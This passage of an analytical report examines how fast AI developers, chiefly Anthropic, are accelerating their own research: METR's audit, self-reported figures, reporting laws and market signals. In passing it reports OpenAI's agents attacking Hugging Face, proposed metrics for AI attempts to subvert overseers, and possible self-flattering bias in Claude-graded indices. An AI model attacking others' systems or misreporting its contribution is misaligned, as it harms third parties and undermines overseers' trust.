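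The camps could make their dispute easier to settle by committing to predictions. Those who expect compounding growth could name a date by which authors should be accepting agents' answers to their unpublished questions, and those who expect a bottleneck could name the task that AI will still fail on that date. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they caution that evidence about AI's ability to set strategy may appear only shortly before full automation. METR's evaluation-design task is one early attempt at such a benchmark.

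### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Economists have tried to state the dispute as a measurable condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. In a METR research note (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper describe it as a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research.

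A loop sustains itself when each advance speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. As a made-up example, suppose that each doubling of AI capability makes research 40% faster but that the next doubling takes 60% more research. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 15.7, so progress slows down unless companies keep adding staff and computing power. If the two percentages are swapped, the doublings take 12 months, then 10.5, then 9.2, and progress speeds up even without more staff or computing power.

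The finding is therefore compatible with rapid progress today, because companies keep adding computing power. It is less reassuring about whether there would be any warning. In the example, if each doubling takes 50% more research than the last and the speedup from each doubling rises from 49% to 51%, the loop goes from just too weak to just strong enough, but the next doubling arrives only about five days sooner. No existing test could detect that difference, so an AI developer could cross this line without anyone, including the developer, noticing.

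### Test results as a signal for officials

Tests can give earlier warning than most evidence from inside companies, because a model has to be capable of a task before anyone can rely on it for that task. But companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and the November results cover only public models. Results for public models are also delayed. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eleven weeks before METR's update. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the trend rises by more than 60% in that time.

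METR publishes its results online, where every government can see them at once, an advantage over a confidential briefing. However, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

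A rising score is also good news for the company that achieves it. The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest time horizon, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope that time horizons keep getting longer.

The time horizon does not indicate a remedy either. The closest thing to an agreed response is in the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's policy includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached it. However, OpenAI wrote that threshold and can change it, and METR had to make its judgement without a time horizon it could trust.

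## Company figures and outside audits of AI research speed

Public tests mostly don't cover unreleased models, but during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures about their own research. METR checked Anthropic's figures from inside the company. METR's estimate is the closest equivalent so far to a bank's outflow figure, but it was published about 13 months after the change it describes.

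### What the companies count

Anthropic's simplest figure is the share of its merged code that Claude writes. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Code is easy to count, but the share is a poor measure of research progress. If Claude writes 500 lines to run an experiment that a programmer once ran with 100, Claude's share of that code is 100%, but the company learns no more from the experiment than it did before.

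Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so the answer must be well below eight. In one textbook model, used here only as an illustration, output rises by

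$$u = 8^{f}$$

where $f$ is coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, output doubles, and if it is half, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every model considered, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a large proviso. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the gain in the first example falls from 2 to 1.6. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

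Anthropic publishes a more ambitious figure, an index of how much AI research and development Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to a September post by Anthropic. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of Claude to overrate its own contribution would inflate the index. A constant bias would distort the level more than the rise, and the rise is hard to attribute entirely to bias. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He projects sixteen months ahead from six months of data, and the work that Claude takes over last may well be the hardest.

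OpenAI announced a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it claimed to have reached its "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A milestone is also a poor gauge of speed, because a company reaches it only once, so it can't show whether research is faster this month than last.

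The highest estimates come from staff opinions. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, one of a line of large models Anthropic introduced in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in individual productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

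The polls are easier to reconcile with the other evidence if employees were thinking mainly of the tasks they use Claude for. By Amdahl's law, doing half of the work twelve times faster makes the whole only about 1.85 times faster.

### More automation without faster progress

Ramez Naam objected in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that automation had risen but the rate of progress had not. All the figures above are open to this objection because they describe how the companies work rather than how fast their models improve. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research but new models improve no faster than before, it is unclear how much that quarter adds to progress.

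A flat rate of progress has at least three possible explanations. Claude may be leading the parts of the work that matter least. Research may also be getting harder, so AI could be doing a great deal just to maintain the old pace. Or the models produced by the faster research may not be public yet. The first explanation supports Naam's scepticism, but the other two would also produce a flat rate for a while.

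Public data gave the objection considerable support. thezvi, who believes that progress is accelerating, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR was able to include, are harder to fit into that account.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them test scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code volumes, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They interviewed about 15 people and met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speedup. METR called the access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building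 AI* that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out, and it depends heavily on computing power, so something else would have had to grow remarkably for progress to speed up. After seeing the evidence, most METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreement remained within the team, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

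The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In METR's words, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before. The confidence interval covers only statistical error under one method. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement after considering the rest of the evidence, including possible flaws in the method.

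METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic has used more computing power every year, but METR is confident that the growth in training compute did not speed up and so cannot explain why progress did. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these cannot explain why it has lasted.

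The published evidence for the 80% is fairly weak. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers described promising directions they had found only because they could try many ideas with little effort. A company would produce similar evidence if it adopted better AI tools around the same time as some unrelated improvement. METR had stronger reasons, but Anthropic redacted most of them.

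METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Most of the analysis behind the conclusion is also missing from the public version.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing, and METR concedes that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers who saw it were unsure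 how to combine it.

METR's independence matters more when readers cannot check its work. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with them. It is hard to guess which way this would bias an estimate of research speed, because a high figure alarms regulators but may please investors.

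### A steeper line or a single jump

Rodriguez thinks the strongest reply to the published scores comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose an index that normally rises 10 points a year rose 19 in the past year. If the whole rise reflects the pace of research, the acceleration factor is 1.9. If 5 of the 19 points came from a single large training run, only 14 reflect the pace of research, and the factor is 1.4.

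The choice of baseline matters about as much. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate also fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and it may have been partly catching up afterwards. If the industry's normal pace was about 36% higher than Anthropic's early record, the same recent progress would be 1.4 times normal. Anthropic may also have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

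The estimates published in 2026 differ mainly in the models they include and the baseline they use.

| Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's August risk report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's November assessment, with newer unreleased models |
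| 1.4 | METR's analysis with other developers' models included |
| 1.4 | Ord's allowance for a one-off jump |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's range across ways of analysing the benchmarks |

Every estimate is above one, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give the estimate more weight than the published chart alone could support, but nobody outside the two organisations can judge how much more.

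All these figures depend on tasks that are easy to grade, as the public tests do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because he thinks coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. If he is right about what it contains, the index would overstate progress in the parts of research that involve judgement. Tests may also understate progress, since AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics while the rise in their scores on mathematical tests has hardly sped up.

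### Anthropic's line of two years in one

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two and that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

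METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. This is less than two, but only by 1.5%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A reader reassured by "less than" would have misunderstood how close the company was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. However, it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

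The wording of the line adds a further difficulty. It refers to progress that AI causes, while the factor of 1.9 is for all progress. If a share $a$ of the acceleration comes from AI and the total factor is $T$, the simplest way to isolate AI's contribution is

$$T_{AI} = 1 + a(T - 1)$$

With $T = 1.9$ and $a = 0.8$, this is 1.72. Another method is to compare today's pace with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI. The other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, so this method gives 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.61. The table applies both methods to METR's range, keeping AI's share at 80%.

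| Total acceleration factor | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace now divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

METR's range runs from well below the line of two to well above it, whether one uses either method or ignores causes and uses the total. At METR's central estimate of 1.9, Anthropic has not crossed the line even if AI caused all of the acceleration. At 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, it has crossed on the first method if AI caused at least 56% of the acceleration. If an authority had promised to act at two, its decision would depend on a definition and on the choice of baseline.

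Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had seen the assessment, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed already. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later agreed in a filing for its share listing, citing its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It had not decided what to do and was evaluating the implications. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since it could have kept disputing this given the measurements. But Anthropic both set the threshold and decides what follows from crossing it, as OpenAI does with its threshold for self-improvement.

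### Why the news took thirteen months

The acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, about thirteen months before METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. By contrast, when Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on a Thursday, its regulators knew that night and California disclosed the figure the next day. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic's August report had already acknowledged some acceleration and two system cards had quantified it. But those were the company's own estimates, and no outsider had examined the data behind them.

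Most of the delay came before the audit began, and a faster audit could not have shortened that part. About ten months had passed by then. The audit lasted 11 weeks, and METR published a week after it ended.

Some of that time was spent waiting for evidence. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month and a typical model scores three points above or below the trend by chance. If the pace doubles, new models are on average three points above the old trend after three months, which is no more than ordinary scatter. After six months they are six points above it. A single model would score that far above the trend by chance only about once in 40 times, so most people would start to take the change seriously. Todd was still asking whether three months of unusual results were the start of an acceleration when Mythos appeared.

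Noise delays the detection of small accelerations much more than large ones. If the pace in the same example rose tenfold, the models would be six points above the old trend within about 20 days. Officials could therefore learn of an acceleration that large sooner than they learned of the doubling at Anthropic, if somebody scored a new model in those 20 days and told them.

Delays also occur because companies keep some models internal, either temporarily or permanently. Anthropic finished training the three newest models in METR's data in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes these newer results. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, another internal model, described in Anthropic's August risk report, was never meant for wide use inside or outside the company.

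Secrecy also has commercial causes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's listing documents, describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, details of what is driving the speedup are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns. Its co-founder McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions, along with the danger of showing others how to go faster. Both reasons would justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

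### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on advanced AI now set some short deadlines for reporting harm and dangerous incidents, but none of the laws below requires a developer to report that the pace of its research has doubled.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, but not a rising acceleration factor.

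Another duty in the California law comes closer, requiring large developers to send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and the duty covers unreleased models, so it avoids two of the causes of delay at Anthropic. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. A developer that believed its research speedup posed no such risk could presumably send a reassuring summary with no figure for speed.

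New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. The deadline applies only once there is an incident to report, and a gradual change in the pace of AI research has no obvious moment that would trigger it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's threshold for training compute. An acceleration rule would need a trigger like this one, which applies before any harm has occurred. However, the threshold measures the size of a training run, and METR found that faster growth in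 training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risk, but this is a much weaker duty than reporting how fast that research is moving.

### Earlier measures and closer access

The simplest improvement would be to report measures that change sooner. In the spring of 2026, well before METR's assessment, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic run larger staff surveys with finer answer options and publish other evidence that might act as a leading indicator. METR criticized the February risk report partly because Anthropic had looked mainly for full automation and neglected the possibility that research would speed up substantially before then. METR later concluded that roughly this had happened, with people still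 in charge and AI mostly assisting them.

Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), propose 14 metrics and rate how sensitive each would be to share. The metrics include how researchers divide their time, how a developer's research budget splits between staff and computing, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them. Several could change before a new model is ready to test. If a developer began to spend far more on running AI agents and its researchers stopped writing code, an official would have reason to look closer within weeks. The official still would not know that progress was faster, because these metrics describe how a company works, which is also the reason behind Naam's objection. They are therefore better grounds for starting an inspection than for a pause.

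Rating each number's sensitivity helps decide who should receive it. A developer could publish the harmless numbers and give the rest to a government in confidence. This would address McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap, as long as the government kept those numbers secret. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested the more forceful step of having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which thezvi supports as a way for Congress to see the full report. A subpoena could recover redacted evidence, but only about something legislators already suspected, and by then much of the delay would have passed.

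Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer for long periods, would learn more, and sooner. They would already have the data and contacts, so they could skip much of the preparation that an 11-week visit requires. Anthropic has committed to accepting them. According to thezvi, this is the only measure the company will adopt alone among those its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September for slowing the industry. McCandlish presents METR's assessment, which began separately, as an example of why embedded evaluators are useful, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to raise the alarm.

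An evaluator who had been at Anthropic since October 2025 would still have needed results from several new models to tell a faster trend from a lucky result. With the scatter in the earlier illustration, detecting a doubling takes about six months, so better access might have cut the delay from 13 months to six or seven. The benefit would also depend on whether the evaluator could speak freely. METR published its work a week after finishing it, but Anthropic could decide which evidence the public saw. If an embedded evaluator had to negotiate each warning with the company in the same way, a government would gain little from the earlier discovery unless it received its own unredacted copy of the findings.

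## Share prices and interest rates as evidence about AI

Investors began trading Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR reported that the pace of the company's progress had nearly doubled. A leading AI developer now has a share price that anyone can watch from second to second, so AI no longer lacks market signals. Long-term interest rates, the cost of renting AI chips and prediction markets may also reflect what people expect from AI. It is hard to tell which expectation moved any of these prices.

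### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but raised the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These prices alone do not show that investors had read METR's assessment and paid extra for the acceleration.

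Investors may have responded to the news METR published on 5 November, but Anthropic's offer price can't be used to tell whether they did. Anthropic had no listed shares that day, so there is no earlier market price to compare with the price after the news. A company also agrees its offer price with its banks, which often set it below what they think buyers would pay, so first-day rises are common.

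Anthropic's revenue gave investors a simpler reason to buy. It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the journalist Andrew Moran. About half of the 2026 figure came in the third quarter. Investors could have justified a high price from those numbers without knowing about METR. Faster research may have increased revenue, since better models attract more customers, but so may more businesses adopting the models Anthropic already had.

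Anthropic was also the first large developer of AI models to go public, and many investors had been waiting for one. The investment firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, its largest request ever. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that small investors traded about $772 million on the first day, a record for a new listing in data going back to 2012. The Nasdaq index, however, had fallen more than 11% since early October. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main American indexes reached seven-month lows on the day of the debut, and this weakness presumably held the price down. Isolating the effect of METR's finding would mean removing the effects of revenue, scarcity and a falling market, and nobody knows how large those were.

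The price has since swung widely.

| Date | Price | Reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | Above the planned range |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | Heavy demand |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | American indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | Nvidia down about 6%, AMD and Marvell over 8% |
| 24 November, before the open | $82.00 | AI shares had rallied the day before without Anthropic |
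| 2 December, close | $111.78 | Shares recovering |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | Nasdaq 100 entry announced that evening |
| 4 December, overnight | $117.12 | Report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target |

The December prices come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German website for private investors. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) confirms that the shares fell below the offer price and later passed their debut price.

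Anthropic's share price rose 48% in the nine days from its November low to its December high, and its research can hardly have changed that much in that time. The press mostly attributed the price movements to worries about AI spending, changes at other technology companies and expected buying by index funds, which have to hold whatever is in their index regardless of what their managers think of AI. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) called Anthropic's entry the latest good news for investors, and the bank JPMorgan estimated that it would lead to more than $12 billion of purchases. But shares in SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the same index, so the effect of such buying is hard to predict.

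### Safety news and the share price

These two weeks don't clearly show how investors react to safety news. At the opening ceremony, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe. The shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have thought the promise would cost them little, or ignored it because he had made a similar argument in September.

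OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could fall. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's stock market listing after the incident. The postponement was public evidence of trouble, but it did not show how serious the trouble was.

The nearest thing to a market reaction came after the American midterm elections in early November. WGCU reports that technology shares sank as investors expected the incoming Congress to crack down on the industry. A fall like this reflects fear of new rules and does not show that investors think AI has become more dangerous. A government that treated it as a danger signal would partly be reacting to expectations of its own behaviour.

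Future announcements will allow a better test, because analysts can now compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same hours. Suppose Anthropic discloses a pause in training and its shares fall 10% while other AI shares fall 7%. If they normally move together, only 3 points of the fall need a separate explanation. But if the change in Anthropic's shares often differs from the others by 3 points on ordinary days, the pause may have had no effect.

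### When danger raises the share price

A developer's share price can also rise when the danger to the public increases, which could mislead a government that uses it as a warning signal. Suppose a developer is worth 100, and faster research gives it a 90% chance of being worth 200 and a 10% chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and does 10,000 of damage to other people. Its shares should rise to about 180, although the expected damage to other people is 1,000. The shares would fall below 100 only if the chance of disaster exceeded 50%.

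The size of the disaster does not affect this calculation. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, so the shares would still be worth 180 if the damage were 100,000. Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies and would lose heavily if a disaster damaged the whole economy, but those losses would appear in the prices of the other companies. The developer's price would still depend on what it was likely to pay its owners.

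An investor who fears that AI will cause human extinction gains nothing by exchanging AI shares for government bonds, because neither would be worth anything afterwards. The fear might lead people to spend more and save less, which could lower the prices of both shares and bonds, but it gives them no particular reason to avoid shares in the company that creates the risk.

A developer's share price is better evidence of danger when the company has to pay for the harm it causes. In the week of Anthropic's listing, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A similar lawsuit against a listed developer could lower its share price, which would give investors a reason to look for signs of unsafe behaviour before anyone sued. Stricter liability would therefore make share prices more informative about danger, but only up to the point where damages used up all the company's assets.

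Even a fall in an AI company's share price would be ambiguous, because investors might have learned that a model was unsafe, that a competitor had overtaken the company, or that its research had slowed. Slower research would be bad news for shareholders but perhaps a relief to a government worried about an intelligence explosion.

### What Anthropic now has to disclose

A company that goes public must disclose more information, some of which may be more useful than its share price. Anthropic devoted dozens of pages of its prospectus to risks, including the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Companies have a strong reason to be candid in a prospectus, because American law lets buyers sue over important errors and omissions without proving intent to deceive. This may help explain why Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that it had crossed its own threshold for research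 acceleration.

Once listed, a company publishes most information on a fixed timetable. Anthropic's prospectus included accounts to the end of September 2026, so on the usual schedule its next regular report is the annual one for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. If its research sped up sharply in January, the first quarterly report to cover that month would come in mid-May. A company has four business days to report certain events, including a bankruptcy, a change of chief executive or a cyberattack that it judges important to investors, but a doubling in the pace of research is not one of them. The cyberattack rule covers the company's own systems and data, so a developer whose agents broke into someone else's network might not have to report it under that rule.

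Disclosure law depends heavily on whether information is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A large acceleration at an AI developer would very likely be material. But US federal law imposes no general duty to publish every material fact immediately. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. Nasdaq goes further and asks companies to publish material news promptly, but it allows a delay when publication would harm a legitimate business aim and the company can keep the matter confidential.

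Anthropic could therefore probably continue to withhold the test scores of unreleased models, the methods behind its acceleration and the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, but it could not tell investors that research was proceeding at its usual pace if it knew otherwise. Because these duties exist to protect investors, a danger that fell entirely on outsiders and was unlikely to cost the company anything might not be material.

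American law requires much faster disclosure when executives sell shares, generally within two business days. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that Amodei sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, the day after the debut, and that the filing appeared the following Monday. The filing probably recorded a sale planned before trading began rather than a loss of confidence. The sum works out at about $83 a share, the offer price, and seven founders each selling that many shares would account for the 23 million that WGCU says they sold in the offering.

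### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

Interest rates may reveal more than share prices about what investors expect for the economy as a whole. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, because they expect to need the money less or not to be alive to spend it. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract savings.

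In its simplest form, the argument is

$$r = \rho + m + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience, $m$ is the yearly risk of extinction and $g$ is the growth of consumption. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in $\rho$, but separating it makes the comparison easier. The last term, $\sigma$, measures how willing people are to consume less in some years and more in others. It equals 1 under log utility, a standard assumption in which each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing.

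With 1% impatience and log utility, 10% growth and no extinction risk give a real interest rate of 1 + 10, or 11%. Growth of 2% with an 8% yearly risk of extinction gives 1 + 8 + 2, also 11%. An official who saw real rates rise to 11% would know that investors expected very fast growth or a high risk of extinction, but not which. The table shows how much the result depends on $\sigma$, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2.

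| What people expect | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 2% growth, 8% extinction risk | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Share prices could in principle separate the two cases. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as consumption, the formula for a share price simplifies to

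$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

where $D$ is next year's dividend. With log utility, the whole stock market is worth 100 times its dividends whether growth is 2% or 10%, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the higher growth. An 8% extinction risk would cut it to 11 times. High interest rates and collapsing shares would then point to fear of extinction. But if $\sigma$ is 0.5, the market falls from 33 times dividends to 9 in both cases. Chow and colleagues conclude that shares are a much more ambiguous guide to expectations about AI than real interest rates are.

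A long-term rate is an average of the short-term rates people expect over many years. If they expect the short-term rate to be 3% for 20 years and 11% for the next 10, the 30-year rate will be about 5.7%. Comparing 20-year and 30-year bonds would show roughly when investors expect the change. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument in January 2023, real rates for periods of 30 to 50 years were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

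### Doubts about the interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries to test the link between growth and interest rates. Real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. This supports the argument when changes in growth are ordinary, but no country in their data has experienced growth close to 30% a year, so applying the result to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

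The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues discuss a related difficulty, that new products could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects to be ten times richer, but also expects to be able to buy a treatment for ageing, might save more now to be sure of affording it. In that case, expecting rapid growth would not raise interest rates, though expecting extinction still would.

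Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. Adding uncertainty to the formula lowers the rate by $\text{Var}/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\text{Var}$ is the variance of growth. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 points. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the rate falls by 8. AI could therefore raise expected growth considerably without raising interest rates, if people became unsure enough about whether they would share in it.

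The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that make opposite predictions about interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are wealthy when the technology arrives will control more of the AI labour, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to near zero. One explanation for such a fall is that the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds fear for their wages. The 2026 paper advises caution in using bond yields to infer what markets expect from AI. That seems right, since a reasonable change in assumptions can change whether a model predicts that rates will rise or fall.

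### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined whether bond prices reacted to new AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields moved between 30 trading days before each release and 30 after, then repeated the analysis with a window half as long. To judge whether the movements could be due to chance, they ran the same calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates.

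Long-term yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall usually began before the release, which could reflect leaks or early access to the models. In the shorter window, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. In the longer window the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence.

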